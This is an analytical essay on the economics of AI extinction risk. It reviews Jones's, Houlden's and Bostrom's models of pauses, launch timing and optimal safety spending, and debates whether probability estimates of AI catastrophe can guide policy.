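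The other change allows a pause. Houlden takes an AI that brings 30% growth at a hazard of 1% a year, and supposes that a six-month pause for safety work would lower the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause paid off only when γ was close to 1 and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell to 0.9%. At best, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighed the benefit of the extra safety.

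Cautious people gain least from a pause because they would not run the AI for long anyway. By Jones's rule, people with a γ of 2 would run this AI for about five years and face a total risk of about 5%, so cutting the hazard by a tenth would lower their risk by only half a percentage point. People with log utility would run it for 80 years at a total risk of 55%, so they have much more to gain from making it safer.

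Houlden then asked how long the best pause would be if the hazard fell by roughly 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden originally found a pause worthwhile only if safety improved quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had selected choices that were better than similar ones but not the best available. The corrected results favor a pause in more settings. Houlden also warns that waiting alone is unlikely to make AI safer, and that any pause would have to come with investment in safety research.

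### The deaths that a delay would cost

Houlden's pause costs people money, but Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the main harm from a pause is lost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might have found cures that would have saved most of them. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will die without it. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

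His calculation counts only people who are alive now. Without superintelligence they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If launching it today has a chance x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

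That is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future. A discount rate of 3% lowers it from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. Bostrom's working paper calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise life expectancy, while his forum version calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the conclusion assumes a revolution in medicine.

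Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Let p be the current chance that a launch kills everyone, r the yearly rate at which research lowers it, m₀ today's death rate and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

rp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p)

The first term is the yearly fall in the risk. The second is the value of an ordinary year of life relative to 1,400 years, which is small. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. The table, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best waiting time without discounting.

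| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching at once is usually better if progress is slow, since waiting achieves little, but a short wait is better if progress is very fast, since the work is soon done. A 3% discount rate generally lengthens the waits, and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens them.

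The death rate in the table is too high. Bostrom sets m₀ at a constant 2.5% a year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years but implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people alive today are young and will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the best wait at a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress rises from 8 months to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population will age. If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3%, the same correction changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years. Bostrom's own ethical assumptions therefore support longer delays than the table shows.

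He also considers people who value each extra year of life less than the last. He points out that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining years and dying immediately. But the γ of 0.26 that he takes from health economics is so low that it implies people should accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years. Estimates of how people trade a few years of ordinary life may be a very poor guide to how they would value years beyond age 1,200.

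Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a life. He accepts that this view would make the best waits significantly longer, but he rejects it because old age now brings illness and loneliness that the new medicine might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that anyone should risk dying at 30 for a chance of reaching 1,400.

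### Build fast, then pause

Bostrom's practical suggestion comes from a more elaborate model, which separates the time until a company can build such a system from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, because researchers could test the actual system and use its help. In one scenario, the system is ready now, and research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% for the year after that, 5% for five more years, and 2% from then on.

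If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. Bostrom calls pauses like the 1.3-year one brief and purposeful, but a risk that started at 20% would still be about 10% when that pause ended. Launching then is still optimal in the model, because further research would be too slow to make up for the deaths and postponed benefits of waiting longer.

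If the system is five years away, the best policy in the model is to build it sooner. With a 20% starting risk, society should build it immediately if it can and then pause for 1.3 years before launch, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress at the end, and Bostrom assumes the size of that burst instead of estimating it. It also depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. He thinks the least dangerous pause is for the leading company to use up its lead over its rivals, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself. But he says such leads are currently only a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his model. If a society sped up development and then nobody could pause, it would have followed only the more dangerous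 part of the advice.

A longer pause would probably need government involvement, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. A ban might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. Computing power could also accumulate during the ban, making later progress more sudden and dangerous. These are reasonable worries about particular rules, and he adds that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But he gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so a government cannot use his list to judge whether a given pause would do more harm than good.

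### Whose lives count, and who decides?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most to Bostrom leaving out future people, especially since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make others care about them. Bostrom replied to similar complaints on the forum LessWrong that he does not hold the view he was analysing, and that it is worth knowing what each moral view implies before combining them.

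Even a little concern for later generations makes the optimal wait before launching superintelligence much longer. One commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. With the death rate Bostrom uses, a 20% starting risk and safety progress that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the wait then grows from 8 months to almost 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

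Somebody who cared only about humanity's survival would wait longer, because ordinary deaths would not be a reason to hurry. The only danger in waiting would be that something else wiped out humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, Stern's figure, the wait in the same example would be about 29 years and the risk at launch about 1%. A similar earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that a risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more risk.

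Haggstrom's second complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. The researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related point in the LessWrong discussion. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while in Bostrom's model a planner decides for everybody and ignores people's wishes for their children or for the world to continue. Bostrom answered that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that a favourable result does not entitle a company to go ahead, just as good odds do not entitle a surgeon to operate on a stranger without consent.

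Jones's planner also decides for everybody, although his model implies that people would disagree sharply. With a γ of 2, a person on half the average American's consumption should accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year to start using his 10%-growth AI, while a person on twice the average should refuse anything above 0.8%. Bostrom similarly argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, he argues, the best launch date is earlier.

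But this assumes that the worst off would get the benefits. Another LessWrong commenter doubts that everyone would receive the longer life. If only a tenth of people got their 1,400 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the simple model would favour launching at any risk below 77%, even though nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing.

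Averages also don't distinguish between a risk that everyone dies and the certain death of the same share of people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also represent the expected share of people killed. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years would therefore count as a small improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people see these differently, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

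Death is the worst outcome in both models. Several commenters think that a failed or badly controlled superintelligence could lead to something worse, such as most people living permanently under the control of a few. If such outcomes are at all likely, every limit above is too high. The limits are also too high if people could get much longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that progress in anti-aging medicine would justify a longer wait. In his first scenario with a 50% starting risk, a collapse in the death rate before launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Critics reply that he treats such progress as a side case and never estimates its likelihood, even though specialised AI might produce it.

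Neither model includes spending on safety. Jones keeps the hazard fixed, and in Bostrom's model the risk falls at a preset rate and at no cost. Jones lists investment in safety first among the things his paper leaves out.

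## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety makes sense in most of the cases he tried. Gilson (2026) converts this to more than $310 billion a year for the United States. Jones's model seems to leave out most of the cost, however, so his conclusion holds only if the risk is higher, or safety spending more effective, than his main case assumes.

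### The Covid-19 comparison

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3%. People responded by limiting what they did, and the economy lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least 0.3%, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

He doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and he concedes that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%. The 0.3% died despite the precautions, so we can't use that figure to work out how many deaths the lost 4% prevented. People could also lower their own risk in 2020 by staying at home, which wouldn't protect them from an AI catastrophe.

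Lashkari points out that the deaths from Covid and the costs of the response were both fairly clear, while the danger from AI and the benefits of spending to reduce it are more speculative. He also compares AI risk to climate change, although climate trends are more predictable and the damage is more concrete. He puts current US spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP, which is close to Jones's 1% and well below most of Jones's other results.

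### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

Jones's formula is a version of the stopping rule from accident law, rearranged to give the share of income, s, that should go on safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is safety spending divided by what people have left to consume. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 years if a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000.

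For a lower bound, Jones supposes that 1% more spending would cut the risk by 0.01% of its current level, so that a 1% chance of extinction would become 0.9999%. This makes effectiveness 0.01. With a risk of 1%, the right side is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend about 1.8% of its income on safety. Jones acknowledges that this is only a rough calculation, because effectiveness and risk both depend on how much society is already spending.

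In the baseline case of his full model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Each full year's GDP spent would halve whatever remains of the reducible part. People have a γ of 2 and place no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

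Almost all of the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes from effectiveness, which is 0.275 in the baseline solution, more than 27 times the 0.01 in the lower bound. The other two factors are smaller in the baseline than in the lower bound. The table shows how the result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
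|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is reducible | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is reducible | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the reducible risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the reducible risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value a future population as large as today's | 29.5% | 0.56% |

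More effective spending can lower the total amount needed to reduce the risk, which is why the figure falls to 12.5% when spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the reducible risk.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could reduce ranged from none to all. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of that reducible risk. The catastrophe came after 5 to 20 years, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

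The 65% is the share of combinations within Jones's chosen ranges that favour a large safety budget. It is not the probability that such a budget is a good idea, because he chose the ranges to reflect his own uncertainty. Someone who thinks the reducible share is probably closer to 10% than to 50% would get a very different number from the same model.

### When the right amount is zero

In about a third of the runs, even the first dollar does less good as safety spending than as ordinary consumption. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Society should spend nothing if

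(share of reducible risk that a year's GDP removes) × (years of spending) × (reducible risk) × (value of life) < 1

The catastrophe comes ten years from now, when a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40. With some discounting, that lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. If p is the initial risk, the baseline numbers give

0.5 × 10 × 0.5p × 120 = 300p

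This is less than 1 whenever p is below one in 300, or about a third of 1%, and the baseline case for spending then disappears. The approximation slightly understates how much the first dollars achieve, so the exact break-even risk is lower, at about 0.24%. Either way, Jones's baseline implies that America should spend nothing if the chance of extinction is 0.1%, but several trillion dollars a year if it is 1%.

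The best amount to spend can also be zero when the risk is substantial but hard to reduce. Jones notes that this happens if either the share of the risk that can be reduced or the effectiveness of the spending falls to a fifth of its baseline value.

### The cost of ten years

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of Jones's paper. He estimates that eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or somewhat more than 10% of GDP a year if people pay over a decade. Yet in his baseline case they pay 15.8% a year to eliminate only a third of that risk. Over the decade, 15.8% of $56,000 a year comes to about $88,000 a person, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000.

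The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model compares one year of spending with the safety that ten years of spending would buy. Counting all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive, which changes most of the results. In the baseline case, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. The break-even risk rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%, and the 1.8% lower bound becomes about 0.18% a year. Of the cases in the table, spending is still worthwhile only in the one that counts the value of future people, at about 5% of GDP a year. A rough recalculation of the simulations suggests that some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of them, instead of 67%.

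The argument still holds for people who think the risk is high. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged and all ten years counted, optimal spending is about 8% of GDP a year. But Jones says his result holds even for people who put the risk at around 1%. For them, it now depends on whether safety spending works better than he assumed.

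### How well would the money work?

In Jones's baseline, removing half of the reducible risk takes a whole year's American GDP, around $30 trillion. That is a very pessimistic view of safety research, which might well work better. If a tenth of that sum were enough, the best level of spending at a 1% risk would be about 2% of GDP a year, even after counting all ten years.

Nobody has measured this number. Jones sets it at 0.5 in the baseline and varies it from 0 to 0.99 in the simulations, without evidence from any safety programme. Such evidence would be hard to get because converting test results into percentage points of extinction risk requires a theory of how extinction would happen, and people who work on AI safety disagree about that. Researchers can test, for example, whether a technique makes a model less likely to deceive its users, but not how much it lowers the risk of extinction.

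A less demanding use of the model is to calculate how much a given budget would have to reduce the risk. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $9,000, or $3 trillion in total. At $10 million a life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that is a tenth of it, and some people will find a reduction of that size quite plausible. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the spending would lower the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points.

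Current spending is a tiny fraction of these amounts. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column from 2025, cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent just over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. That is 0.03% of the sum Jones thinks could be justified. McAleese used grant databases, which would miss much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. For comparison, CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts all US federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

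Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give an exact figure but that the right one "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is much easier to defend than 15.8%. Suppose the next $10 billion would remove a tenth of the reducible risk in his baseline, or 0.05 percentage points. It would save 170,000 American lives on average, worth $1.7 trillion. The case for spending that $10 billion would be overwhelming, but we could infer almost nothing from it about the next $300 billion, which might go to researchers who don't yet exist or to projects that a sensible funder had already turned down. Jones's model assumes that returns diminish only gradually, and it doesn't limit how fast the field can grow.

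### What the formula leaves out

Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" and says economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. His objections mostly concern what Jones had to simplify to get an answer.

Jones's total leaves out catastrophes without deaths, such as a permanent dictatorship. Including them would raise the value of safety spending if the same research prevented them, but it might not. Tools that let a company control its AI perfectly would reduce the danger of the AI killing everyone, but they could also help whoever runs the company take over a country.

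Jones also treats the risk as a known number. Lashkari suggests a model in which people dislike not knowing the probability, and so choose the policy that does best under the least favourable estimate they consider plausible. This kind of caution can favour either more spending or less. A planner who thought the risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% would act as if it were 5%, which favours spending more. But the effectiveness of spending is uncertain too. If one plausible possibility is that the risk is 5% and money can't reduce it, that is the worst case for every budget, and the planner does best by spending nothing.

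Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development. Neither of Jones's papers lets society choose both at once. Lashkari notes that most of the measures Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect development. If a company tests a model for three months before release, it gains some safety, but its customers get the model three months later. Jones would count the testers' salaries but not the delay. He could also overstate the cost of safety, because research that makes AI more reliable often makes it more useful, and that benefit might offset some of the spending.

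### Smaller accidents

In an October 2025 study from RAND, an American research organisation, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger asked what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI accidents to justify the costs. They did not try to calculate the best amount to spend. Their approach suits this subject because people can often agree on what a measure costs but not on what it achieves.

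The study also covers less extreme accidents than Jones's. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) explains that he and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. The costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, but all the scenarios fall well short of a national catastrophe.

The larger the accident a safety measure could prevent, the less it has to reduce the chance of that accident to justify its cost. To pay for itself by preventing an accident that would cost $10 billion, a programme that costs $1 billion a year has to lower the yearly chance of the accident by 10 percentage points. If the accident would kill all 340 million Americans, and each death is valued at $10 million, the programme has to lower the yearly chance by only about one in 3.4 million. The first reduction is much harder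 to achieve, but a regulator could check after some years whether the programme was achieving it, which nobody could ever do for the second.

Smaller accidents also make it worthwhile to prepare for failure. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents despite any safety devices. Jackson expects the same of AI agents in power grids, supply chains and company databases, and thinks that enough such accidents could cancel out AI's benefits. If he is right, some of the money should go on backups, emergency plans and ways to disconnect a faulty system. These measures would greatly help a country that lost its payment network for a week, but would be no use in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

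### From spending to rules

Jones told Gilson that international agreements like those on nuclear weapons might be needed. His idea of a tax on AI chips, at the scale he has in mind, would severely restrict development as well as raise money. Lashkari put American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in 2025. Raising 1% of GDP by taxing that investment would have roughly doubled its cost, and companies would presumably have built much less.

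The main loss from a restriction is that people get AI later or not at all. Jones's 2025 model can't measure this loss because it assumes that safety policy doesn't affect income, but his 2024 assumptions allow a rough estimate. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% a year to 10%, and a rule delays it by one year. Consumption in every later year is then about 8% lower than it would have been. With a γ of 2, much of that loss matters little because people will be far richer by then. The total harm is about the same as losing two-thirds of one year's consumption today. To justify that, the rule has to lower the chance of extinction by roughly 0.4 percentage points, about four times the reduction needed to justify spending 1% of GDP for a decade.

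If AI would also have halved a death rate of 1% a year, another 0.5% of the population would die because of the delay, and the rule would have to lower the risk even more, by nearly 0.9 percentage points, to be justified. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% could hardly support such a rule, though they could still support a large research budget. If the risk were 20%, the same rule would have to remove less than a twentieth of it.

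Most rules would delay AI by much less than a year. Requiring companies to report serious accidents would cost them very little, so the requirement would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk only very slightly. A government therefore has to justify each rule separately, which requires some idea of how well the rule would work.

The evidence on this is thin. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 US-based experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures, in three rounds in early 2025. The experts weren't very optimistic about any of them. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought stricter measures were the least promising, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do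 what.

These ratings are weaker evidence against strict rules than they look. The experts rated each measure's desirability and feasibility, and they thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. A measure can therefore score badly because Congress won't pass it, even if it would work well. The political forecasts also date from early 2025 and may be out of date. The ratings don't estimate how many percentage points any measure would take off the risk, and a government needs that estimate to apply Jones's calculation to either a research programme or a licensing law.

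## Where do the probabilities come from, and can policy rest on them?

Jones tried a range of figures for the chance that AI will kill everyone, without making his own estimate, and cited AI researchers' estimates. Almost every probability in this debate comes from asking people, since no AI catastrophe of that size has happened and no accepted theory predicts one. Their answers range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

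### Asking researchers and forecasters

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within 100 years. The mean answer was about 14%. The medians that Jones cites were 5% and 10%, so a minority with very high estimates must have pulled the mean up. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers don't give the chance of extinction alone, which Jones needs.

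In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting things like political events) spent months making estimates and trying to change each other's minds. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

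Whether some policies are worthwhile depends on which group is right about the risk. On Jones's 2024 assumptions, a rule that delayed AI by a year would have to lower the chance of extinction by roughly 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who put the risk at 0.38% would reject that rule even if it removed the danger completely, while someone who put it at 3% would accept the rule if it removed a seventh of the danger.

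The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from different general views of how the world works, which more evidence about AI may not change.

Those numbers are old for such a fast-moving technology, and newer ones depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the 2030 figure rises to 1%.

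A panel convened by researchers at MIT gave much higher figures for the same year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel counted as a catastrophe anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The event in the other study would kill at least 800 million people, so the two sets of answers don't contradict each other, and a headline about a "10% chance of catastrophe" means very little without the definition.

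Some of the latest forecasts come from AI systems. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) discusses a project involving Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the idea of superforecasters. The project's AI-generated forecasts put the risk below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Such systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). About a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime, and nobody has yet shown how much they have improved. This limits their use for regulators, whose questions are nearly all conditional.

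Public figures disagree even more than the panels do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that predictions vary so much because people are clueless, and that the predictions therefore tell us little about the world.

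The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. Online commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* mention a gap of six orders of magnitude between the public's answers in percentages and in odds. They expect a smaller effect among superforecasters, but even a gap of three orders of magnitude would turn an estimate of 0.38% into about one in 260,000.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates

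Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting is useful in general, but they object to governments restricting what people may do because of a probability that nobody can justify to a sceptic. A forecaster could try to justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a personal record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these can justify a probability of extinction caused by AI.

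Car insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk well from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to classify, but Tetlock argues that people could still have compared a Greek exit from the euro with other failed negotiations or treaty withdrawals. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these can be used to determine whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

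A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and physicists can calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy farming worldwide. AI forecasters have no equivalent theory. Some estimate when powerful AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and has nothing to do with whether people could control the AI.

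The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment.

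Suppose two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the first forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

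The hundred million follows from the 1% floor, which we can call ε. The two forecasters differ only on the questions below the floor, which are a fraction ε of the total. On those questions the average gap between their logarithmic scores is also of order ε, so across all questions it is of order ε², or about one in 10,000. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck moves the average score over N questions by about √(0.1/N). For that to be smaller than ε², N has to be of order 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million.

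But this assumes that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would score identically on every question above 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough on either score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, a little over 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could plausibly run a test of that size with industrial accidents or insurance claims. A forecaster who passed it would have shown skill with rare events but not with AI, so the argument against relying on track records depends mostly on the lack of a reference class and much less on the need for a hundred million questions.

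Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. In the AI safety community, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement long concerned about existential risk. Survey respondents may differ from people who don't reply. Published medians can then anchor the next round of estimates, particularly when organisers reward forecasters for predicting each other's answers.

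Another of their reasons is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of the plausible range. This is less convincing, because the score rewards reporting the mean, which is the number an expected-loss calculation requires. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the score rewards the mean, and suggest that a median might better match what we call a true belief.

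AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay republished under that title in autumn 2026, deliberately leaves out reasons why estimates might be too low. It argues that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. The 2026 version adds that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

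### Acting without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make predictions, but in vaguer words. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1% and another 30%. Numbers also let people track a danger as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to about 70% in mid-February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Forecasters can do something similar for AI by predicting nearer events, such as test results and new laws, so that everyone can see who is repeatedly surprised. This is a good reason to keep forecasting, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 0.4% chance of extinction from a 3% chance, because the Ukraine question had an answer within three months.

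Numbers can be vague too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would use that label only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

A second, stronger reply is that a government that rejects a safety rule because nobody knows the probability is still acting as if the rule would remove less than the break-even amount of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise against restricting AI development and say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable.

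The reply doesn't support any particular estimate, however. A government's refusal to adopt a rule reveals only an upper limit on how much good it expects from the rule, and it may have other reasons for refusing, such as a belief that it has no right to impose heavy costs on such weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. That approach works for cheap measures with other benefits, like better security at AI companies, but it would rule out the measures people are arguing about, which are worth their cost only if the danger is large.

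Another commenter on the essay points out that the usual question doesn't give policymakers the two estimates the expected-loss argument requires, the chance of catastrophe with a rule and the chance without it. Analysts can calculate asteroid risk as if nobody would respond, and for climate change they can describe a world that makes no effort to cut emissions. But it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions. A superforecaster who says 0.38% may be assuming that governments will step in, in which case a government would be wrong to treat the low figure as a reason to do nothing.

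The MIT panel came closer to asking the right question, which is how much action would reduce the risk. Its members also estimated, again by guesswork, how large each risk would be if people adopted cost-effective safety measures. IDM reports that every estimate was lower under this assumption, although five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

### When a model might be wrong

Suppose an analyst has a model that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and is 90% sure that the model is right. If it is wrong, the analyst thinks the chance is 10%. The overall probability is then

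0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1%

Almost all of that total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. A model that put the chance at one in a billion would still leave the total at 1%. To get it below 0.1%, the analyst would have to be more than 99% sure of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom's general point that, for unlikely disasters, possible errors in the assessment often matter more than the assessed risk.

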